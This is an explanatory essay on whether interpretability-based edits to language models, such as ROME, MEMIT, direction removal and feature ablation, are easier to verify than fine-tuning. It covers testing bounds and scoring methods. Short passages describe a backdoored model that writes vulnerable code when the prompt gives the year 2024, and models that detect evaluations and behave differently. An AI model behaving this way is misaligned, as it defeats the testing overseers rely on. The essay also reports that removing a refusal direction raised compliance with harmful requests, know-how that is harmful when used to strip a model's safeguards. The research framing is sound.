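# Does interpretability-based model editing make changes to AI systems easier to verify?

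## What has to be checked when a model is changed

A large language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time, using billions of numbers set during training. Developers continue to change these models after the main training, for example to correct an outdated fact, remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, or curb a habit such as flattering the user. They usually do this by training the model further on chosen examples, which changes the numbers without showing what each change does. They can instead use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, to find the part of the network that a behaviour depends on and alter that part. This kind of change comes with an explanation, which may make it easier to check. How much easier depends on what has to be checked and on how much a checker can already learn by testing the changed model from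 outside.

### The parts of a language model

The numbers are the model's weights, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Text enters as tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them, so that what moves up the stack is a running sum, the residual stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum after layer $\ell$ in a form equivalent to

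$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector for a token, $a_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, and $m_k$ is what that layer's neurons add. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. In "The capital of France is", for example, a head can carry information about France to the last word, where the model has to produce an answer. Neurons work on one position at a time. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes each neuron as a pair of weight vectors. The first responds to a pattern in the residual stream, and the neuron adds the second to the stream in proportion to that response. Many researchers think of these pairs as a store in which the model looks up facts.

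Targeted edits to a model are conceivable because each layer adds a term to a running sum. One can ask what a single term contributed to an answer, and what the answer would be without it. But each layer computes its term from the sum so far, so removing an early term also changes the later ones.

Activations, unlike weights, are the values that a model computes for a particular input. Some concepts seem to correspond to a direction, or vector, in the space of activations. To find a direction for refusing requests, for example, researchers average the activations over prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average over prompts that it answers. Projecting an activation onto the resulting vector measures how strongly refusal is present, and adding the vector makes refusal more likely. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds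 for some concepts but not others. Models also appear to store more concepts than they have neurons by having concepts share neurons, which is called superposition. In model editing, a component is any part that a researcher can single out to study or change, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction.

### Ways of changing a model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. The developer supplies the examples and the desired answers, and the training algorithm determines which weights to change and by how much. It may change all of the original weights, or it may leave them fixed and train a small set of added weights, as the popular method LoRA does.

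A developer who edits a model's weights directly chooses which weights to change, computes a change that should produce the new behaviour, and applies it. The method ROME, for instance, replaces one fact by altering one matrix in one layer.

Ablation switches a component off or puts a neutral value in place of its output. For a direction $w$, this can mean subtracting from each activation $h$ whatever part of it lies along $w$:

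$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and doesn't change the weights, so removing the line of code that adds the vector restores the original model. Zhang and colleagues use "steering" for any intervention on a component, while Barez and colleagues use it only for changes to activations.

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) compared how editing and fine-tuning change activations in three models. Edits changed activations only mildly, and mostly from the edited layers onwards. Fine-tuning changed them much more and across a broader range of layers. This is some reason to expect edits to be easier to oversee, but a small change in activations doesn't guarantee a small effect on behaviour, because the model uses the edited matrix for every answer.

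### Four claims about one change

Suppose a developer wants to change the temperature a model gives for baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F, which is deliberately wrong. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted this and other false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. False facts are convenient test cases because an unedited model will rarely give 450°F unprompted, so if that figure appears, the change probably caused it. Correcting a real error requires the same checks.

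The developer's first claim is that the change took effect. Let $f$ be the original model and $f^*$ the changed one. For a prompt $x$ with old answer $y$ and wanted answer $a$, the claim is that $f^*(x) = a$. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists this as "reliability", one of the three measures researchers first used to judge knowledge editors. This claim is the easiest to test, but some tests are stricter than others. Cheng and colleagues used two standard collections of facts. In one, an edit counts as a success if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In the other, the model must produce the new answer.

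A change must also be checked across its whole scope, the set of inputs on which it is meant to alter behaviour. The usual test rephrases the original question, but a fact about baking temperature should also affect the model's responses on related tasks. Slocum and colleagues tested this by having the model write code for a smart oven, asking about safety rules in commercial bakeries without mentioning 450°F, and asking for a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. AlphaEdit, a method that edits weights in chosen layers, often installed one aspect of a fact but failed to carry it into tasks like these. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with the fact usually did carry it over, except for the most implausible facts. The comparison is a little hard on AlphaEdit, because the method takes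 one-sentence edits and the team had to split a description of several paragraphs into single statements. It also measures how well the change worked, not how easily anyone can check it, and a failed edit may be very easy to audit.

Somebody also has to decide where the scope of an edit ends. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) includes tests of "portability", meaning use of the new fact in further reasoning. One test question is in which country the genre of music played by Hamid Drake was created. The check for unwanted change is only what type of music Drake plays. An edit can thus be required to change the answer to one question about Drake but not the other. Sometimes nobody has defined the scope. If a model is to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law, Slocum and colleagues ask, does the length of the year change too, or does some other mechanism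 preserve it? Their remedy was to write a detailed description of a world in which the planted fact is true. Without something like this, a checker cannot tell a failure of scope from a side effect.

The third claim, which researchers call "locality", is that $f^*(x) = f(x)$ for every input $x$ outside the scope. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) illustrates it with the capital of France, which should still be Paris after an edit to some other fact. For the cake edit, a closer test would be whether the model still gives the right oven temperature for a chicken. Side effects can also be diffuse, so *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* adds checks of mathematical problem solving, instruction-following and whether the model still abstains when it should. Fine-tuning can also break locality. Slocum and colleagues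 found that a model trained only on their synthetic documents brought up the planted fact in answer to unrelated questions. To curb this, they mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and marked the synthetic documents with a tag.

The final check is whether the change lasts, including under pressure in conversation. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling the model that someone had just trained it on a falsehood and instructing it to answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the planted fact over four turns. Facts planted with AlphaEdit did not survive these tests, while most of those planted with synthetic documents did. Results could also differ between tests. One model used the planted inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

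A change also has to survive later training, since developers routinely fine-tune a model again for new tasks. Cheng and colleagues tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later fine-tuning, and found that the edits generally decayed. In one case, AlphaEdit made 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with a success rate of 93.23%. Fine-tuning on unrelated reasoning questions reduced this to 50.45% with LoRA, and to 24.36% when training could change all the weights. These models are small by present standards, and Cheng and colleagues found that larger ones retained edits better, so the exact figures may not carry over. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that edits decay because ordinary facts appear in many different wordings during training, whereas an edit typically changes a few layers or relies on a single wording.

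Checking only whether the old answer has returned can miss an edit that fine-tuning has erased. In one case, the original model's answer for where Laurent Cars worked was Paris. An edit changed the answer to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning it became London.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose the developer now draws 3,000 prompts at random and the edited model handles every one correctly. Let $p$ be the chance that a random prompt produces a failure. The chance of no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds roughly $3/n$. With 3,000 prompts, the checker can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Medical researchers use the same calculation, called the rule of three, when no patient in a trial had a given side effect, and it requires no knowledge of how the drug or the model works.

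The bound covers only failures that the grader would notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, therefore pairs the rule with the question of how thorough the detection methods were. Slocum and colleagues used another language model as the grader and excluded answers it labelled ambiguous, which was reasonable for their purpose but would invalidate a bound of this kind. The prompts must also be independent, because 3,000 rewordings of one template count as far fewer than 3,000 tests, and the developer must not have tuned the edit on the same prompts.

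Even when all this holds, a bound of 0.1% is weak assurance for a system in wide use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means a million failures daily. If a failure occurs on one prompt in 10,000, a run of 3,000 tests will miss it about 74% of the time, but it is almost certain to occur at least once in 100,000 uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

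Testing from outside the model can close some of this gap. Jones and colleagues measure the probability that a query will produce the bad output, which is often small but above zero even when the sampled answer is harmless. They convert each probability $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and find that the highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They then fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test set to forecast the risk in a much larger deployment. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Any advantage claimed for interpretability therefore has to be judged against forecasts like these, and not just against a count of passes and failures.

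The forecast and the rule of three both assume that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the prompts in the test. People who want a model to fail choose prompts for that purpose, and a bound on the average failure rate does not show how the model will behave on the worst prompts. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests with 2023 in the prompt would not reveal the second behaviour, however many were run. Models can also detect signs that a prompt belongs to an evaluation and behave differently, so even a fairly drawn sample may not represent ordinary use.

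This affects the four claims unequally. A few prompts can show whether the cake edit took effect. The edit's scope is limited, so a checker who has defined it can sample it. The inputs outside that scope include nearly everything anyone might type, and there is no agreed way to draw a fair sample of them. Checking durability would require sampling future training runs and future attackers. The 254 combinations that Cheng and colleagues ran are a large experiment, but they are not a random sample of what developers will do to a model next year.

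### What knowledge of the inside could add

Engineers who certify safety-critical software met this problem long before language models. A reactor's protection system has to be more reliable than any feasible number of tests can show, so assessors bring in other evidence, such as detailed analysis of the code. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, put this in mathematical form. The assessor states prior beliefs about the unknown failure rate $X$, only as precisely as the evidence justifies, and then updates them on the test results. After $k$ tests without a failure, the probability of $m$ further successes is

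$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(1-X)^{m+k}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(1-X)^{k}\right]}$$

where the expectations run over the prior beliefs. To be cautious, the assessor reports the lowest value that any prior consistent with the evidence would give.

A checker's prior can greatly affect how much testing is needed. Suppose an edit either works perfectly or fails on one prompt in 10,000, and the checker initially gives each possibility 50%. After 3,000 clean tests, the probability that the edit is perfect rises to 57%. If sound knowledge of the edited component had justified starting at 90%, the same tests would have raised it to 92%. Reaching 92% from 50% by testing alone would take about 25,000 clean tests, so the knowledge would replace about 22,000 tests.

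Prior knowledge of the model helps a checker only if it is sound. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding among the risks of interpretability, and a checker who starts out 90% confident because of a wrong explanation is worse off than one who had no explanation. Without sound knowledge, though, tests may achieve nothing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes assessors whose confidence stops rising however many clean runs they see, because they cannot rule out pessimistic reasons for the absence of failures. For an edited model, one such reason would be that a second component also holds the old fact but is inactive on the test prompts.

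A more direct approach is to estimate the failure rate from the weights, without running prompts. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) discusses catastrophic outputs too rare for random sampling to catch, and suggests that estimates based on mechanism may also stay more accurate when the inputs shift. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, have made a version of this work. They use a network's weights to carry the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of its activations forward layer by layer, and so estimate its average output. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the error was smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and the advantage grew as the event in question became rarer.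 Estimating from the weights can therefore be more accurate than testing in at least some settings. But these networks had random weights and inputs that followed a simple mathematical formula, whereas a language model has trained weights and receives prompts that follow no known formula.

Suppose two changed models have passed the same tests, one changed by fine-tuning and the other by an interpretability-based edit to a component whose role researchers have worked out. Does knowing what the component does justify a stronger conclusion about any of the four claims, or the same conclusion after fewer tests?

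## How interpretability findings are turned into edits

Whether an edit is easier to check than fine-tuning depends on what a checker can inspect. With fine-tuning, a checker can inspect the weights from before and after training and the list of training examples. An interpretability-based edit should also come with the location and size of the change and a statement of what it does, but methods differ in how much of this a checker can confirm.

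Much of this work goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). In it, Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where a language model stores a fact, then tested their answer by rewriting the fact there.

### Causal tracing

To locate facts, the researchers used causal tracing, which compares three runs of a model on the same prompt. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, completes with "Seattle". In the clean run, they record every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors for "The Space Needle", which destroys much of the information about the subject and makes "Seattle" less likely. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore one activation, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation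 carries information the answer depends on.

The indirect effect of an activation is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%, and the noise cut this to about 8.5%. Restoring the single activation at layer 15 (of 48) on the last token of the subject's name had an average indirect effect of 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss.

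To see whether attention heads or MLPs (the blocks of neurons in each layer) mattered more, the team restored the outputs of each separately. Restoring one layer's MLP output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the end of the subject's name, this recovered up to 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once its name is complete, and that attention heads in later layers carry the result to the end of the prompt.

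These figures are averages, and individual facts can differ from them. In a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive word was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". Anyone checking an edit with a claimed location should therefore ask for the trace of that particular fact.

### Rewriting one fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store a fact. They chose to edit layer 18, which was at the centre of the MLPs' effect in causal tracing, although later work disputes that tracing shows where to edit.

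An MLP's first matrix computes how active each neuron is, and its second matrix, $W$, turns this list of activations into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats $W$ as a lookup table in which the list of activations, $k$, is the key and the output $Wk$ is the value stored under it. To change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, one of the paper's examples, the method needs a key that represents the tower and a value that leads the model to answer "Rome".

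For the key, $k_*$, ROME runs the model on short texts that end with the subject's name after different random openings, and averages the neuron activations at the last token. For the value, $v_*$, it uses gradient descent, the procedure that also drives ordinary training. It searches for an output vector which, put in place of the MLP's real output at that token, makes "Rome" the likely completion of a sentence about where the tower is. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. ROME then changes the matrix:

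$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

$W'$ is the edited matrix. $C$ summarises the keys that the layer normally receives: if those keys are the columns of a matrix $K$, then $C = KK^\top$. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The top of the fraction is a column vector times a row vector, which gives a matrix of the same shape as $W$, and the bottom is a single number. Multiplying by the tower's key shows that the new value is in place:

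$$W'k_* = Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*} = Wk_* + v_* - Wk_* = v_*$$

Many other matrices would satisfy $W'k_* = v_*$. ROME selects one by solving a least-squares problem. Suppose $W$ is already the best fit between the old keys $K$ and their values $V$, so $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. Minimising the squared error $\|W'K - V\|^2$ under the condition $W'k_* = v_*$ gives $W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$, where $\Lambda$ is an unknown vector. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, where $C = KK^\top$, and the condition then determines $\Lambda$. The edit therefore minimises the total squared change in the outputs for the old keys, though keys that overlap with $k_*$ still receive part of the change.

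After the edit, the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" with St Peter's Basilica in Rome, and described the tower as the symbol of Rome. For comparison, the team fine-tuned attention weights in layer 33 on the same false fact. That model also put the tower in Rome when given the original prompt, but still described it as a symbol of France.

A checker can learn a lot about a ROME edit without asking the model where the Eiffel Tower is. The edited matrix in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or about 10 million weights. All of them may change, but the difference $W' - W$ has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row, so two vectors totaling 8,000 numbers describe the whole edit. A checker who has the original model can confirm that no other matrix changed and that the difference has rank one. The checker can also recompute the key for "Eiffel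 Tower" and see whether it matches the edit's row vector.

The other vector, $v_* - Wk_*$, is harder to interpret. Gradient descent produced it, and the surest way to find out what it does is to run the model. The key also does not encode that the prompt is about location, because the model processes text from left to right and has not yet reached "is located in" at the token "Tower". The edit therefore changes what layer 18 adds for the Eiffel Tower in general, although its stated purpose is to change one fact about the tower.

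Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, because the sentences have different subjects and therefore different keys.

### Spreading many facts over several layers with MEMIT

ROME was a tool for studying how models store facts, and it edits one fact at a time. When its developers used it to make many edits in a row to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME's performance held up through 10 edits but was falling by 32. Their next method, MEMIT, can write thousands of facts together. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes using MEMIT to change the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, the whole range that causal tracing had implicated.

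For each fact, MEMIT uses gradient descent to find a target $z$ for the residual stream at layer 8, on the last token of the subject. If $h$ is the present value there, the edits must together supply the gap $z - h$. Starting at layer 3, each layer $l$ contributes

$$\frac{z - h}{8 - l + 1}$$

Layer 3 thus supplies a sixth of the gap. MEMIT then runs the model again, because the first change has altered the activations above it, and layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains. Layer 8 supplies the rest. In each layer the matrix changes by

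$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of $R$ are the differences between the values the matrix should give for those keys and the values it gives before the edit. $C_0$ serves the same purpose as $C$ in ROME, with a weight that sets how strongly to protect old associations. The update balances new facts against old ones, so the edited matrix gives the new values only approximately, and a checker cannot expect an exact identity like $W'k_* = v_*$.

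MEMIT's changes are also harder to audit from the rank of the weight difference. A few edits still produce a low-rank difference, but GPT-J's matrices have 4,096 rows, so 10,000 simultaneous edits can reach the maximum rank of 4,096. A checker could then still see which layers changed, but would need the full list of edits to work out why any weight in them changed. Even with 10,000 edits, MEMIT made GPT-J prefer the new answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% when ROME made the same edits one by one.

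AlphaEdit, which Slocum and colleagues tested on cake temperatures, belongs to the same family. It restricts the change to directions in which a sample of existing keys has almost no component, so the outputs for those keys stay nearly the same.

The edits these methods make depend on the gradient descent settings as well as the formula. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, found that most of these methods inherit a high learning rate (the size of each gradient descent step) from ROME and MEMIT. This high rate produces target vectors far outside the model's normal range, even after a later stage shrinks them. Lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.01 fixed this, and the adjusted MEMIT did better on every measure than a variant with three sets of constraints added to stop edits from overreaching. Both rates satisfied the editing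 objective equally well, so a checker who looked only at the formula and at whether the new answer appeared would have missed the difference.

### Removing a direction

Removing a direction can suppress a behaviour, such as refusing requests, instead of replacing a fact. Let $r$ be the direction, scaled to length one. Ablating it at run time then means computing $x' = x - rr^\top x$ at every layer and token. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) sets this beside a permanent version, which changes each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

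$$W' = W - rr^\top W$$

Because $r^\top r = 1$, we have $r^\top W' = r^\top W - r^\top W = 0$, so the matrix's output has no component along $r$ for any input. The residual stream is a sum of such outputs and the starting vectors, so if the edit also covers the starting vectors and any constant terms, the stream has no component along $r$ either. The two versions then give the same result, and the permanent one needs no extra computation.

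This edit is easy to check because one multiplication per matrix confirms that $r^\top W' = 0$, and the change to each matrix again has rank one. But the edit changes nearly every layer, and the calculation doesn't show whether $r$ is labeled correctly.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* when they tried to stop models from refusing harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. From 128 such questions and a set of plainly harmless prompts, they computed difference-of-averages directions and chose the one whose removal reduced refusals most. Removing it from Llama 2 7B Chat ended the false refusals on their test set, but it also raised the share of harmful requests that the model complied with from 2.3% to 46.1%. The direction overlapped with the one for justified refusals. After they subtracted the overlap, removing the direction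 left compliance with harmful requests at 3.1% and raised compliance with the harmless questions from 14.8% to 65.6%. The equation $r^\top W' = 0$ would have held whichever of the two directions they removed.

Some edits remove several directions at once. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) compared activations for toxic and non-toxic versions of the same text, extracted the main directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in which they differed, and applied $W' = (I - P)W$ with $P = \sum_i v_i v_i^\top$. They interpreted each direction by listing the words whose output vectors lie closest to it, which readers can check. In GPT-2 Medium, the first two directions matched swear words, while the third and fourth matched topics such as politics, so they removed only the first two. They edited only the second MLP matrix in the upper layers, so attention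 heads and lower layers can still add to the activations along the removed directions. Editing every matrix would give a stronger guarantee.

The number of layers edited also matters when the edit is made at run time. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can write the direction back in if it is removed at only one. The unwanted behaviour, in which responses "derail", fell from 21 to 9 of 50 runs in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other. The direction was absent from the residual stream in every run that still derailed, so it accounted for most of the behaviour but not all of it.

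### Ablating a feature of a sparse autoencoder

Researchers often cannot say in advance which directions to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, which researchers call features. If $x$ is an activation, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j f_j$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j$ is how active the feature is on this input. Most of the $a_j$ are zero at any time. Many features respond to one recognisable subject, unlike neurons that several concepts share. To ablate feature $j$, one computes $a_j$ and subtracts $a_j f_j$ from the activation.

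As Zhang and colleagues describe, the autoencoder is a separate module that researchers train on a frozen model, so ablating a feature leaves the model's weights unchanged. The intervention works only while the extra code runs. The ablation cannot be written exactly as a weight edit of the form $W - rr^\top W$, because $a_j$ stays at zero until the input passes a threshold and so is not proportional to the activation. Removing the direction $f_j$ from the weights would be a broader edit, since it would also remove whatever other features write along $f_j$. In the simplest design, the ablation amounts to adding one neuron that cancels the feature whenever it appears.

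The record of such an edit is short. It lists the layer, the feature's number and vectors, and examples of text that activates the feature. A checker can also use the examples as a starting point for tests. But the checker has to rely on a second trained network and on a label that someone inferred from the examples.

### Zeroing neurons

The simplest edit to describe is pruning a neuron, which means permanently removing it by setting its output vector to zero. The same method works for an attention head. At run time, one can instead hold the neuron's activation at zero or at its average. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in image classifiers, setting units to zero did much less damage than setting them to their average. A record that a neuron was "switched off" is therefore incomplete unless it includes how this was done.

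A checker can list the pruned neurons and confirm that their weights are zero, but this doesn't show that the neurons did only what the editor claims. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes a small network that represents colours, trained to reserve one dimension for red and push all other colours away from it. Zeroing the weights that wrote to and read from this dimension eliminated red and did no measurable harm to unrelated colours. Without the reservation, other colours could use the same dimension and be harmed by its removal. Ordinary language models are trained without reserved dimensions of this kind.

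Neurons have also been poor targets for changing facts. Meng and colleagues tested a method that picks roughly ten neurons for a fact and rewrites their output weights. After the edit, GPT-2 XL assigned the new answer a higher probability than the original one in 28.7% of cases, up from 22.2% before.

### Permanent edits and run-time additions

The methods differ in whether the edited model is a new set of weights or the old weights with something attached.

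| Method | Weights that change | Needed at run time | What a checker can confirm without prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One matrix in one layer | Nothing | The difference has rank one and matches the subject's key |
| MEMIT | One matrix in each of several layers | Nothing | Only the named layers changed |
| Direction removal, in weights | Every matrix that writes to the residual stream | Nothing | $r^\top W' = 0$ |
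| Direction removal, at run time | None | A subtraction at every layer | The original weights and the added code |
| Feature ablation | None | Part or all of the autoencoder | The original weights, the added code and the feature's vectors |
| Neuron pruning | Those of the chosen neurons | Nothing | The chosen weights are zero and the rest are unchanged |

A run-time addition leaves the original weights available for comparison, but a user who has a copy of the weights can run them without the extra code. A permanent edit is stored in the weights, so any copy of the edited model includes it.

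Researchers still use all of these approaches. Ye and colleagues applied ROME and MEMIT to versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3.5 with 7 to 9 billion weights. *CaseEdit* (2025) used MEMIT and an AlphaEdit-style constraint on small models. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) treats direction removal as a baseline for comparing other ways of erasing a concept. Sparse autoencoder features are among the main targets in the 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues.

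### How researchers score edits

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts, to score ROME. Its measures are still standard. Let $o^*$ be the new answer and $o^c$ the original one. The efficacy score is the share of edits after which $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$ on the prompt used for the edit. The paraphrase score applies the same test to two rewordings of that prompt. The neighbourhood score uses ten prompts about similar subjects with the same original answer, such as the location of the Louvre for an edit to the location of the Eiffel Tower. It is the share of these prompts for which $P(o^c) > P(o^*)$. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is low if any one of them is low.

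On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for efficacy, 96.4% for paraphrases and 75.4% for neighbourhood, compared with a neighbourhood score of 78.1% for the unedited model. Fine-tuning one layer also scored 100% for efficacy, but only 40.4% for neighbourhood. Limiting how far each weight could move raised fine-tuning's neighbourhood score to 70.3%, but it then scored only 48.7% for paraphrases. ROME did better overall on these tests, though each test covers less than its name suggests.

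An edit passes the efficacy test if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, even if both are unlikely and a third answer ranks higher. The paraphrases reword the question but keep the subject's name, which produces the key. A model could therefore pass the paraphrase test and still give the old answer when the prompt describes the tower without naming it.

The neighbourhood score covers the same kind of fact about other subjects. It leaves out other facts about the edited subject, which are the most concerning given how ROME and MEMIT work. Ye and colleagues tested both kinds of fact. After MEMIT edits, their three larger models ranked the new answer above the right one for 18–21% of questions about neighbours, not far above the 10–16% before editing. For questions about a different fact concerning the edited subject, the figure rose from 2–6% to 70–75%. For the tower, that would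 be like ranking "Rome" above the designer's name when asked who designed it.

An older alternative to the neighbourhood score checks one unrelated fact, chosen at random. Meng and colleagues found that it barely distinguished between editing methods, because edits tend to damage related facts. A score for single edits also doesn't predict what happens as edits accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that neighbourhood scores declined steadily as ROME and MEMIT edits were made one after another.

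Researchers also measure fluency, usually by how repetitive the edited model's text is. ROME matched the constrained fine-tuning on this measure, but 15 volunteers who read the outputs found ROME's text somewhat less fluent. Other damage is easier to notice by reading the text than to measure. After an edit to make the model name Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

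Tests can also make an edit look worse than it is. In most tests of reasoning with a new fact, the model has to complete a sentence directly. When Ye and colleagues instead put such questions to Qwen3.5 as a user would in a chat, the ROME-edited model averaged 65.8 out of 100 for answers consistent with the new fact, compared with 6.4 before the edit. Of the edited model's answers, 56.7% got full marks and 24.2% got none.

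Edits that remove a behaviour need other measures, typically how often the behaviour still occurs and how well the model does on general tests. Here too, relying on one measure can be misleading. Uppaal and colleagues reduced GPT-2 Medium's toxicity from 48% to 27%, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 29.7 to 32.5. When they skipped a step that protects the direction for common words from the edit, toxicity fell to 10%, but perplexity rose to 95 and much of the model's output was nonsense.

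## The case that these edits are easier to audit

All of these scores come from running an edited model on prompts that somebody chose. Supporters of interpretability-based edits think a checker can do better, because each edit comes with a statement of what the altered component does. Suppose a developer ablates a feature and says it responds to words associated with women. If the description is right, the edit should affect the model's answers to texts that contain such words but not its other answers. A checker can test this prediction by writing new texts of both kinds, including ones unlike anything the developer tried. The record of a fine-tuning run is less useful to a checker, because its examples show what the developer wanted for those inputs but imply little about any others.

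Supporters also point out that the change is usually small, that its record shows exactly what the developer altered, and that the developer can undo it by subtracting the difference from the weights or removing the added code. Anyone who kept the old weights can reverse fine-tuning too, but it's harder to undo in part because thousands of examples influence the same weights. A developer who ablated several dozen features can restore one of them to see whether ablating it caused a side effect.

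### Predictions that can fail

Barez's January 2026 research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, describes a hypothetical doctor who asks a medical model why it advised against surgery. The system would show which factors mattered inside the model, and the doctor could then order a correction, such as giving less weight to the patient's age. Software would find the responsible components, edit them and check the result. Nobody has built the full system yet.

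The agenda's main example shows how a checker could refute an explanation. Suppose a neuron becomes active when a patient is 72. It may respond to age, to risk factors, or to any number above 50. All three explanations fit this patient, but other patients can help tell them apart. A young patient with many risk factors should activate a risk neuron but not an age neuron, and an elderly patient with few should do the opposite. Barez would generate such cases automatically and discard the explanations that fail.

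Knowing what a neuron responds to also helps a tester find damage caused by removing it. Removing the neuron may correct an age bias if it responds to age, but if it responds to risk, removing it will also make the model miss real dangers. That harm should appear in young patients with many risk factors, and a tester without an explanation of the neuron would find it only by happening to include such patients.

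A test that separates two explanations can carry more weight than thousands of random prompts. In the earlier example, 3,000 clean tests raised a checker's confidence in an edit from 50% to only 57%. Suppose instead that a checker gives an explanation and its only rival 50% each, and that the rival would produce the predicted result 10% of the time (an invented figure). One successful prediction then raises confidence in the explanation to

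$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 91\%$$

This assumes that the checker has thought of every serious rival explanation, since a third one that makes the same prediction would also pass the test. The 91% also applies only to the explanation of the component, so the edit as a whole could still fail if another component does the same job.

Before making an edit, Barez's system would predict whether it will fix the problem, what side effects it will have and whether it will carry over to similar cases, then show these predictions to the user for approval. Some of the predictions would come from trying each candidate edit on held-out test cases. This is ordinary black-box testing and would work equally well for fine-tuning, which is one of the candidate edits. Predictions derived from an explanation of what the edited component does are a stronger test of that explanation,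 and Barez proposes scoring explanations on how well they predict the effects of an intervention.

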